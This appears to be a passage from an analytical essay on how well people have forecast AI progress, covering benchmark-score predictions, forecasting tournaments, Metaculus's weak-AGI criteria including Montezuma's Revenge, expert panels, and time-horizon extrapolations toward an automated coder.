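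Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to judge, since a benchmark is a fixed test with a published result, but they also have a longer record of surprises. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that they expected the best program to score 12.7% by June 2022, and that many thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely. The result was about 50%. Steinhardt adjusted well. In 2023, the results on MATH and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his own forecasts, while other forecasters were too low again.

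A 2022 tournament compared specialists with *superforecasters*, people with top records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The olympiad result was the biggest surprise. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%.

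The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both expected much more progress on carbon capture and green hydrogen than occurred, so neither underestimated technology in general. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later published an analysis of the results.

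| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

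Two of the five medians were almost exact, but the one for FrontierMath was raised by forecasts made after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, partway through the survey. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered later forecast much higher scores.

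The same people's forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise three of its ratings of how dangerous its models were. It raised all three, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, though three questions are far too few to conclude much from.

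These forecasters were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. That half forecast faster progress on the benchmarks but was about as accurate as the rest. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* noted that the group's median date for HLMI was 2030 and that its benchmark forecasts had been about right, which would "naively indicate" that HLMI was on track for 2030. The word "naively" is warranted because people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the same argument would put HLMI on track for their dates too.

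### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked for forecasts of AI scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median expert's 2030 figure about five years early.

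A reader's comment under that post makes the miss look less dramatic. GPT-5.2 solved five of the test set's 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had already solved three different problems. With so few problems, the uncertainty around GPT-5.2's score of 33% runs from roughly 12% to 62%. Still, the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. Its *time horizon* is the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the best time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from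 the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'. Even if the time horizon took a year to double, it would have reached the experts' forecast by early July.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes the widest comparison of forecasters, looking back over 18 months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the expert panel himself, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually the only ones who were too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

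His own forecasts also missed. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2026, a figure the companies passed by July.

Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in about 2054. An example would be one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The expert panel was much closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a median probability of 60% that AI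 would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The experts were widely split, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance at around 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd's ranking deserves some caution. Company leaders rarely state a probability or say what would count as success, so grading them takes more interpretation than grading a panel's numbers. Todd also chose the "six to 18 months" rule after seeing the results. More importantly, nearly all of his questions depend on the same trend, so in a period of unusually fast progress the most optimistic forecasters will score best on many of them, whether or not they have any special insight.

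*AI 2027*, the most detailed aggressive forecast, has a mixed record. Published in 2025, it is a scenario describing AI progress up to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they had described. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. However, the scenario underestimated revenue, giving the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

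### From milestones to strong AI

The 32 milestones provide less evidence about the experts' accuracy than 32 independent outcomes would, because their outcomes are linked. Language models achieved several of them at about the same time. If the tasks were independent and the experts' probabilities correct, the number achieved by 2023 would usually be within about two of the expected nine. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between tasks, it would often be off by six. The count of ten therefore fits the experts' probabilities well, but it would also be unsurprising if those probabilities had been much too high or much too low.

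Small probabilities are even harder to check. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of many unrelated events, another gives 3%, and 10% is correct. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by only 0.0049 on average, so it would take about 300 events to distinguish that advantage from chance by two standard errors. We can't use the milestones to determine whether the same respondents' 10% for HLMI should have been 3% or 20%.

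The date of HLMI also depends on the slowest tasks, while a Brier score averages over all of them. If each of 32 independent tasks had a 90% chance of being done by some date, the chance of all 32 being done would be about 3%. If instead either all the tasks would be done by that date or none would, it would be 90%. Respondents could therefore forecast every task perfectly and still be far off about HLMI if they misjudged how closely the tasks were linked. Surprises in text, code and mathematics are weaker evidence about the date of HLMI than surprises in the last physical jobs would be.

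Three studies found little or no connection between the two kinds of forecast. In the 2019 survey, Horowitz's team compared 266 people's dates for HLMI with their dates for milestones. People whose HLMI dates were twice as far away put the milestones only about 5% further away, and the true figure could easily be zero. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risks, including risk from AI. In the 2025 survey, people with early and late dates for HLMI forecast the year's events about equally well.

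None of these studies was large enough to rule out a weak connection, but there is also good reason to expect no connection. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that strong AI is decades away. A central difference between them is how much they think can be learned from benchmarks about the distance to HLMI. Two people who disagree about this can predict the same scores for next year and still place HLMI decades apart, so seeing those scores won't resolve their disagreement.

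Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated AI progress on benchmarks and mathematics. Superforecasters, who tended to give the lowest chances of rapid progress, were surprised most. This record weakens the case for dismissing a 10% chance of near-term strong AI on the grounds that AI forecasts are usually hype. It also makes a very low probability harder to defend by appealing to general forecasting skill, though it doesn't establish what the probability should be.

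One question from the 2022 tournament, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, comes closer to testing the number directly. It leaves the definition of AGI to him. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The two groups will score 0.0001 and 0.0081 if he doesn't affirm it, which is hardly a difference, and 0.98 and 0.83 if he does. In the second case, the specialists will have given the outcome nine times the superforecasters' probability.

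## Public forecasting questions built on Montezuma's Revenge

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, defines AGI with written criteria rather than leaving the definition to one philosopher, whose judgment forecasters would then have to predict along with the technology. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question written by a Metaculus user in January 2020, defines "weakly general AI" by a list of tests, one of which is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The question cites expert surveys with answers ranging from 2040 to well past 2100, and invites forecasters to narrow that range. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its full text.

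### What a weakly general AI has to do

The system must meet four conditions, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- **Conversation.** It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a program and try to tell which is which. The test has to be of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for fooling judges in text alone.
- **Common sense.** It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande data set. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the hammer cracked the tile because it was brittle", "it" means the tile, but if "brittle" becomes "heavy", it means the hammer.
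- **Mathematics.** It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In 2016 that was a score of 600. The system sees only images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **Montezuma's Revenge.** It must learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

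A single "unified" system has to do all of this. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays. Anthony writes that this requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs, not to test introspection.

A hundred hours is ample time for a person but not much for the usual Atari programs. DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge after about 924 hours, and even MEME needed up to about 1,800 hours per game to pass the human baseline across the whole benchmark.

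A "confident credible statement" from the system's developers that it could meet the criteria is enough, without a public demonstration. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official answer is then the date when someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the vote comes much later, so that date may already have passed while the question is still open.

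Metaculus also has a stricter question about the first "general AI system". Its conditions need only be achievable by *some* humans. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, they include a two-hour Turing test in which people can send images and audio as well as text, and the judges try hard to expose the machine. The system also needs general robotic abilities and high scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and APPS, a set of programming problems, but the conditions do not include Montezuma's Revenge.

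### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Each forecaster uses sliders to spread probability over the possible dates, and can revise the result at any time. Metaculus averages everyone's latest curves, much as Grace and colleagues do for their surveys, but it gives newer forecasts more weight. Under the formula that the site has published, the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, and forecast *n* gets a weight of

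$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1,800 active forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry about half the total weight, so the community date can move a long way in a few weeks even if most participants haven't looked at the question for years.

In early September 2025, Metaculus had forecasts from 1,675 people on weakly general AI. Their combined forecast was a 25% chance of it arriving by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by May 2030. Forecasters could also assign probability to dates after 2200, which received 2.2% in the combined forecast. This option lets them express serious doubt that the event will ever happen, which the surveys' gamma curves do not allow.

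The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* notes that anyone can take part, so we can't use the results to learn what any particular profession thinks. The advantage over a survey is that the forecast stays up to date.

### How the dates have moved

The Metaculus community date for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder. It later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, records an even earlier Metaculus date of October 18, 2025 at the time the market opened. In more recent readings, the date moved later and then earlier again.

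| Reading | Weakly general AI | Stricter AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| September 5, 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to May 2030) | — |
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| February 26, 2026 | — | April 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | — | September 2032 |
| June 20, 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | — |
| July 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 8, 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

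The dates in brackets are the points where the combined curve reaches 25% and 75%.

Between September 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later. Some delay is natural when an event fails to happen, but the expected wait also grew, from 19 months to 24, while AI systems were improving quickly. Then, within five weeks, the date moved almost ten months earlier. The page gained 65 comments between the June and July readings, so many people were evidently paying attention to it again. Under the site's weighting, a few dozen new forecasts could have caused much of the change.

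### Four conditions at once

Suppose that each of the four conditions has a 90% chance of being met by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all four are met is

$$0.9^4 = 0.6561$$

or about 66%. If they stand or fall together, because one advance would satisfy them all, it is 90%. It could even be as low as 60%, if the failures never coincide and each adds its own 10% to the chance of missing the date. A forecaster who judges each condition perfectly can still be wrong by tens of percentage points about the whole.

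The three conditions about language and mathematics are probably closely linked, since the same kind of training improves performance on all of them. The fourth condition, Montezuma's Revenge, is less closely linked to the others. Suppose that each of the first three has a 99% chance of being met by a given date and the game has a 30% chance. The chance of meeting all four is then 29% if they are independent and 30% if they are as closely linked as possible. In that case, the forecast for weakly general AI depends almost entirely on the forecast for the game.

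Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarized a tally by Stefan Schubert that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, shared in March 2026. Schubert credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge.

The tally is a little generous. OpenAI reported a Winogrande score of 87.5% for GPT-4, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have met that condition on the data set the question names. The tally also credits a different model for each of the three conditions, although the question requires a single system. And a model trained on much of the internet has very probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge might not pass any current language model on mathematics. Still, newer models are better at all three tasks, and few people would now doubt that one model could do them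 all.

### A game that few people were working on

Reaching the rooms is feasible. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans* describes an earlier OpenAI program whose best version found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, and occasionally all 24. But that program was specialized for games and could not have taken the SAT. The difficulty is finding the rooms with so little play, using a system that also meets the other conditions.

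Research on Atari gave labs little reason to combine exploration with learning from little play. Labs working on exploration let their programs play for years of game time, while those working on learning from little play mostly used the Atari 100k benchmark, which leaves out games like Montezuma's Revenge.

Forecasters overestimated how much attention Montezuma's Revenge would get. In early 2021, 35 of them answered Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), about the best score a model would reach by February 2023 without built-in knowledge of the game. Their median forecast was 1.08 million points, but the actual answer was 43,791. That was the bottom of the question's range, so the record had apparently not changed in two years. The forecast date for weakly general AI moved more than twenty years earlier between 2020 and 2025, so progress on the game can hardly have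 been the main cause.

As with Angry Birds, neglect can delay an answer even after the technology is ready. If models could already meet every condition, and there were a 30% chance each year that someone would demonstrate this convincingly, the median wait would still be about two years, which happens to match the community's wait in June 2026.

Another Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), complicates this explanation. Forecasters predict when an AI will learn the game in less than 30 minutes, a two-hundredth of the time that the main question allows. Their median was February 28, 2026 in August 2025, and April 29, 2026 by early November, almost 18 months earlier than the date for weakly general AI. Anyone who believed both dates must have expected something other than the game to cause the delay, such as the requirement for a unified system.

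However, only 62 people had answered the 30-minute question, and learning to play needn't mean visiting all 24 rooms. Their combined curve in November also put a quarter of the probability before April 26, 2025, which was already more than six months in the past. Many of the forecasts were probably out of date, though some people may have thought that a lab had already succeeded without anyone noticing. April 2026 has since passed, apparently without a success.

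The main question refers to an older one, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017), which drew 90 forecasters. Their last estimate before the question closed in August 2018 was June 2019.

### Headline or fine print

People disagree about whether the forecasters are predicting when these criteria will be met or when some vaguer idea of AGI will arrive. Some read the date as a forecast about the criteria alone, and note that regular users of the site are used to spotting where a question's rules differ from its headline. Others suspect that many participants answer the headline, which originally asked about the first "artificial general intelligence" system, though the conditions were much the same.

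There is some direct evidence that people read the rules. One trader on the Manifold market bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements." But that market was to resolve on whether industry experts agreed, so the trader may have relied on requirements that didn't apply to it.

The two Metaculus dates give mixed evidence on whether forecasters were answering a general question about AI progress. From October 2025 to the following spring, the stricter date moved nine months earlier, while the date for weakly general AI had moved eight months later by June. That is hard to explain if everyone was answering the general question. From October to July, though, the expected wait fell by about 44% for both questions, from 2.0 years to 1.1 for weakly general AI and from 7.6 to 4.3 for the stricter question, as it might if the same general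 news had moved both. Metaculus could test this further by asking the same people for a date with the game condition removed.

Some observers think the detailed resolution criteria have kept the question open too long. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, calls the question "resolved in spirit since 2020", citing GPT-3 and Agent57. But these were separate systems, one for text and one for Atari, so calling the question resolved means disregarding both the requirement for a single unified system and the Montezuma's Revenge requirement. Alexander (2026) complains more generally, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that people are always caught out by the resolution criteria on Metaculus and prediction markets.

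The best argument for keeping the game is that it tests abilities the other conditions don't. A system could learn to talk, resolve pronouns and do school mathematics almost entirely from text. To explore the labyrinth, it has to act, remember where it has been and recover from mistakes. Without the game, the question would be much further from what most people mean by general intelligence. Even the stricter criteria may be too weak. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny Manifold market, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

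The announcements of September 2026 show how much claims of AGI can differ from the criteria in forecasting questions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition. Six weeks earlier, the Metaculus question about *weak* general AI, a lower standard, had still been open.

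Whoever is right about the forecasters, quoting the date as a forecast of "AGI" without the criteria is misleading. The criteria also affect forecasts that use weak AGI as a starting point. In October 2025, the median estimate from 332 Metaculus forecasters was that the first superintelligent AI would arrive 32.8 months after weak AGI. If neglect of the game delays the weak AGI date, that interval gets shorter without any change in how fast AI improves.

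### Astra plays the game

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug posted a video of Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge through level 3. This is the most direct evidence so far that a general model can meet the condition that had seemed to be keeping the question from resolving. Krug was unsure whether the run should count, because the model paused to reason.

The pauses probably do not break the time limit. The criteria allow "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play, which most naturally means game time, since researchers routinely run Atari games faster or slower than a person would play them. Even if the pauses counted, such a run might still fit within the limit. Notebookcheck reports that when a user called CozyBlaze had Astra play the puzzle game Portal, the game froze while the model was reasoning, and the whole recording was about 24 hours long.

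A better objection is that pausing the game is unfair. Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps as well as a good memory, and pausing makes the timing much easier. The question specifies "standard controls", and the professional tester who set DeepMind's human baseline couldn't pause. A judge who sees the condition as a test of learning and exploration would probably accept the pauses, but one who sees it as a test of playing as people do might not.

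A player can also get through level 3 without exploring all 24 rooms. And Astra may have known the map from its training data. The criteria require the system to learn from "just visual inputs", but they don't explicitly forbid earlier reading about the game, although they do limit earlier exposure to SAT exams.

Astra itself must still meet the other conditions. For the Turing test, AGI Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it warns against crediting one system with what others have done. Astra would very likely pass, but someone has to run the test, or OpenAI has to say confidently that the model meets all the criteria.

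The question was open on July 26, 2026, and no resolution seems to have been announced since. If the judges accept the video and evidence on the other conditions, they could backdate the answer to September 2026. That would be about a year earlier than the community's median forecast in July and close to its 25th percentile.

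## Expert panels and small forecasting teams

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus without explaining their answer. Recruited panels and small forecasting teams put in far more work. Panels answer sets of questions and write down their reasons, and the teams publish forecasts under their own names, along with the models behind them. Their forecasts still differ widely. In spring 2026, the typical expert on one large panel gave strong AI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. In November, a team of six authors put the chance at 35% to 65% before 2028.

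### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a 2022 contest between superforecasters and experts. Their benchmark forecasts proved too cautious, and the tournament also asked them about strong AI. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on the questions for four months, refining their forecasts in teams. The organizers gave prizes for good written arguments.

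The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant years they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will answer. This gives participants a reason to take the question seriously, but it also discourages them from sharing their own view if they think all the others are wrong.

One question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and another was when "advanced AI", defined by a list of tests, would arrive.

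| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| People answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| People answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |

"All experts" includes people who study nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, as well as the AI specialists. Only five specialists answered the Bostrom question, so the 9% is the middle of five answers. Even if the five were a random sample of AI specialists, a 94% confidence interval for the median of the whole profession would run from the lowest answer to the highest.

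### Naming a judge

When a named judge decides how a question resolves, one neglected game can't keep it open for years, as Montezuma's Revenge could on Metaculus. A well-informed judge can consider everything a system does, and forecasters don't have to agree on a definition first.

The drawback is that they have to predict the judge as well as the technology:

$$P(\text{affirms}) = P(\text{AGI})\,P(\text{affirms}\mid\text{AGI}) + P(\text{no AGI})\,P(\text{affirms}\mid\text{no AGI})$$

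Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance by 2030, with a 60% chance that Bostrom would have recognized it by then if it existed and a 2% chance that he would affirm it if it didn't. Her answer should be 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.9%. Almost two fifths of that comes from the possibility that Bostrom affirms AGI prematurely. The claims by Nvidia's and OpenAI's leaders in September 2026 suggest that premature announcements are a real possibility, and the superforecasters' 1% allows very little probability for them.

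For the later dates, forecasters presumably treated Bostrom as a stand-in for any sensible judge. The superforecasters put more than half of their probability between 2050 and 2100, and Bostrom, who was born in 1973, would turn 77 in 2050 and 127 in 2100.

### Advanced AI and the follow-up survey

To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. Hadshar considers this harder than Metaculus's weak AGI question and easier than its strict one. When the tournament closed at the end of October 2022, the Metaculus dates for those two questions were 2028 and 2040, both far earlier than the superforecasters' 2060.

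The superforecasters' 90% range for advanced AI began in 2035. GPT-6 Astra's play suggests that a general model might meet all four conditions in the next few years, which would be before that range begins.

A follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, produced some strange answers. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or an equally profound change. They had earlier given a higher chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. These answers could be consistent, because the definitions differ and more people answered the follow-up, but others could not. AI specialists gave a 15% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output in one year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%. When the question omitted the label and asked whether output would grow that fast by 2100,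 they gave only a 5% chance, despite the extra thirty years.

Indirect questions also produced higher estimates. Hadshar put superforecasters' answers about computing costs and similar trends into researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which gave about a 35% chance by 2070. When asked directly, superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI at 3.8%. Hadshar warns that the model depends on many other inputs, which the superforecasters might not accept.

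The long discussion brought superforecasters closer together. The spread of their answers to the Bostrom question fell by 42% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI specialists tripled, though there were only five specialists and one person changing their mind could have caused this. The superforecasters' agreement doesn't show that they were accurate, since they underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did. Their teams had discussed some sensible reasons for late dates, such as a shortage of training data and the possibility that the last part of the problem is the hardest. They also noted that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record and that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

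### A panel that keeps answering

In June 2025 the institute behind the tournament launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to answer a new set of questions every month for three years. The eighth set went out in April 2026, so the panel must have skipped a few months. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

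More than half of these experts are therefore economists or policy specialists, unlike the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. This may matter less than one would expect, because 32 of 408 comparisons between kinds of expert in the first three surveys were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

In the survey of April and May 2026, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this if it happens at all. AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The definition allowed the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This definition is close to strong AI and much easier to meet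 than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

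It is easy to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that leaves out the "if". Multiplying by the 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the overall probability reaches 50% only in about 2057. (This is approximate, because the medians for the two steps may come from different people.)

Here the panel replaces Bostrom as judge. A majority vote depends less on one person's opinions, but persuading half of a large panel may take a while after a system meets the definition. The institute has planned the panel only until 2028, so any vote in 2050 is hypothetical. A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

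LEAP's main advantage is that it surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results can't come from a change in who was asked. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes of mind were small, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

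Experts can give answers that are hard to reconcile even when they think about a question for longer. In the same spring survey, the median expert forecast for METR's time horizon at 80% success was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implied a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert date for reaching eight hours was 2030, so each doubling after 2026 would have to take two and a half to three years. Some panelists may have expected progress to slow that sharply, but I suspect the 2030 date mostly reflects a preference for round numbers. Superforecasters said 2028, which requires a much smaller slowdown.

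### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

LEAP's first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer cures by itself. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely produces good new ideas, though it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.

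For each scenario, panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose it, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress. When the institute announced the results in the autumn of 2025, it wrote that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although panelists had not given the scenarios probabilities.

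A critic on the EA Forum objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win the election. Similarly, a panelist who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even though she gives a majority no chance of choosing it. Another panelist might think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, and he should also answer 23%. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability of a majority between zero and 46%.

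To turn the share into a probability, one has to know how the panel would vote in each case. If *p* is the probability that progress really is rapid, the expected share is

$$S = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

where *a* is the share who would choose "rapid" if it were true and *b* is the share who would choose it anyway. With *a* at 80% and *b* at 10%, a forecast of 23% means that *p* is about 19%. The institute didn't ask for *a* or *b*, and it's unclear how many panelists thought about the question in this way. Some may simply have entered their probabilities.

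The critic also complained that the slow scenario was already very ambitious and that there was no option for anything slower, citing the institute's own finding that wording can change an estimate enormously. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower worlds too, and that some panelists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true. The author defended the voting format, saying it lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question with no objective result.

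That defense of the question is fair, but it doesn't justify how the institute first reported the answers. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement, which now describe the 23% as the expected share of panelists. The figure is therefore not a probability of strong AI by 2030. The later AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

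### Extrapolating from METR's time horizon

The AI Futures Project is a small team that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, who worked on the team's scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the other members' medians were later still. He suggested reading the scenario as a fast outcome, at about the 80th percentile.

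Since then the team has published regular updates. Much of its work concerns the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. To date it, the team picks a time horizon that would correspond to such a system and estimates how soon METR's measurements will reach it. In the simplest version, the wait is

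$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{H_{\text{AC}}}{H_0}$$

where $H_0$ is the present time horizon, $H_{\text{AC}}$ is the one an Automated Coder needs, and *D* is the time the horizon takes to double.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes how these inputs changed that spring. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because new models had continued a fast trend and METR had revised its measurements. He also reduced the horizon required for 80% success from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

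With a starting point of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and a working year of 2,000 hours, the old inputs require about 12 doublings and give a date of autumn 2031. The new inputs require 10.4 doublings and give autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than the formula's because the team's full model allows each doubling to come faster than the last and lets AI speed up AI research. If each doubling took only 10% less time than the one before, the autumn 2029 date would move to mid-2028. Under that assumption, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, which shows that the measurements do little to constrain the later part of the curve.

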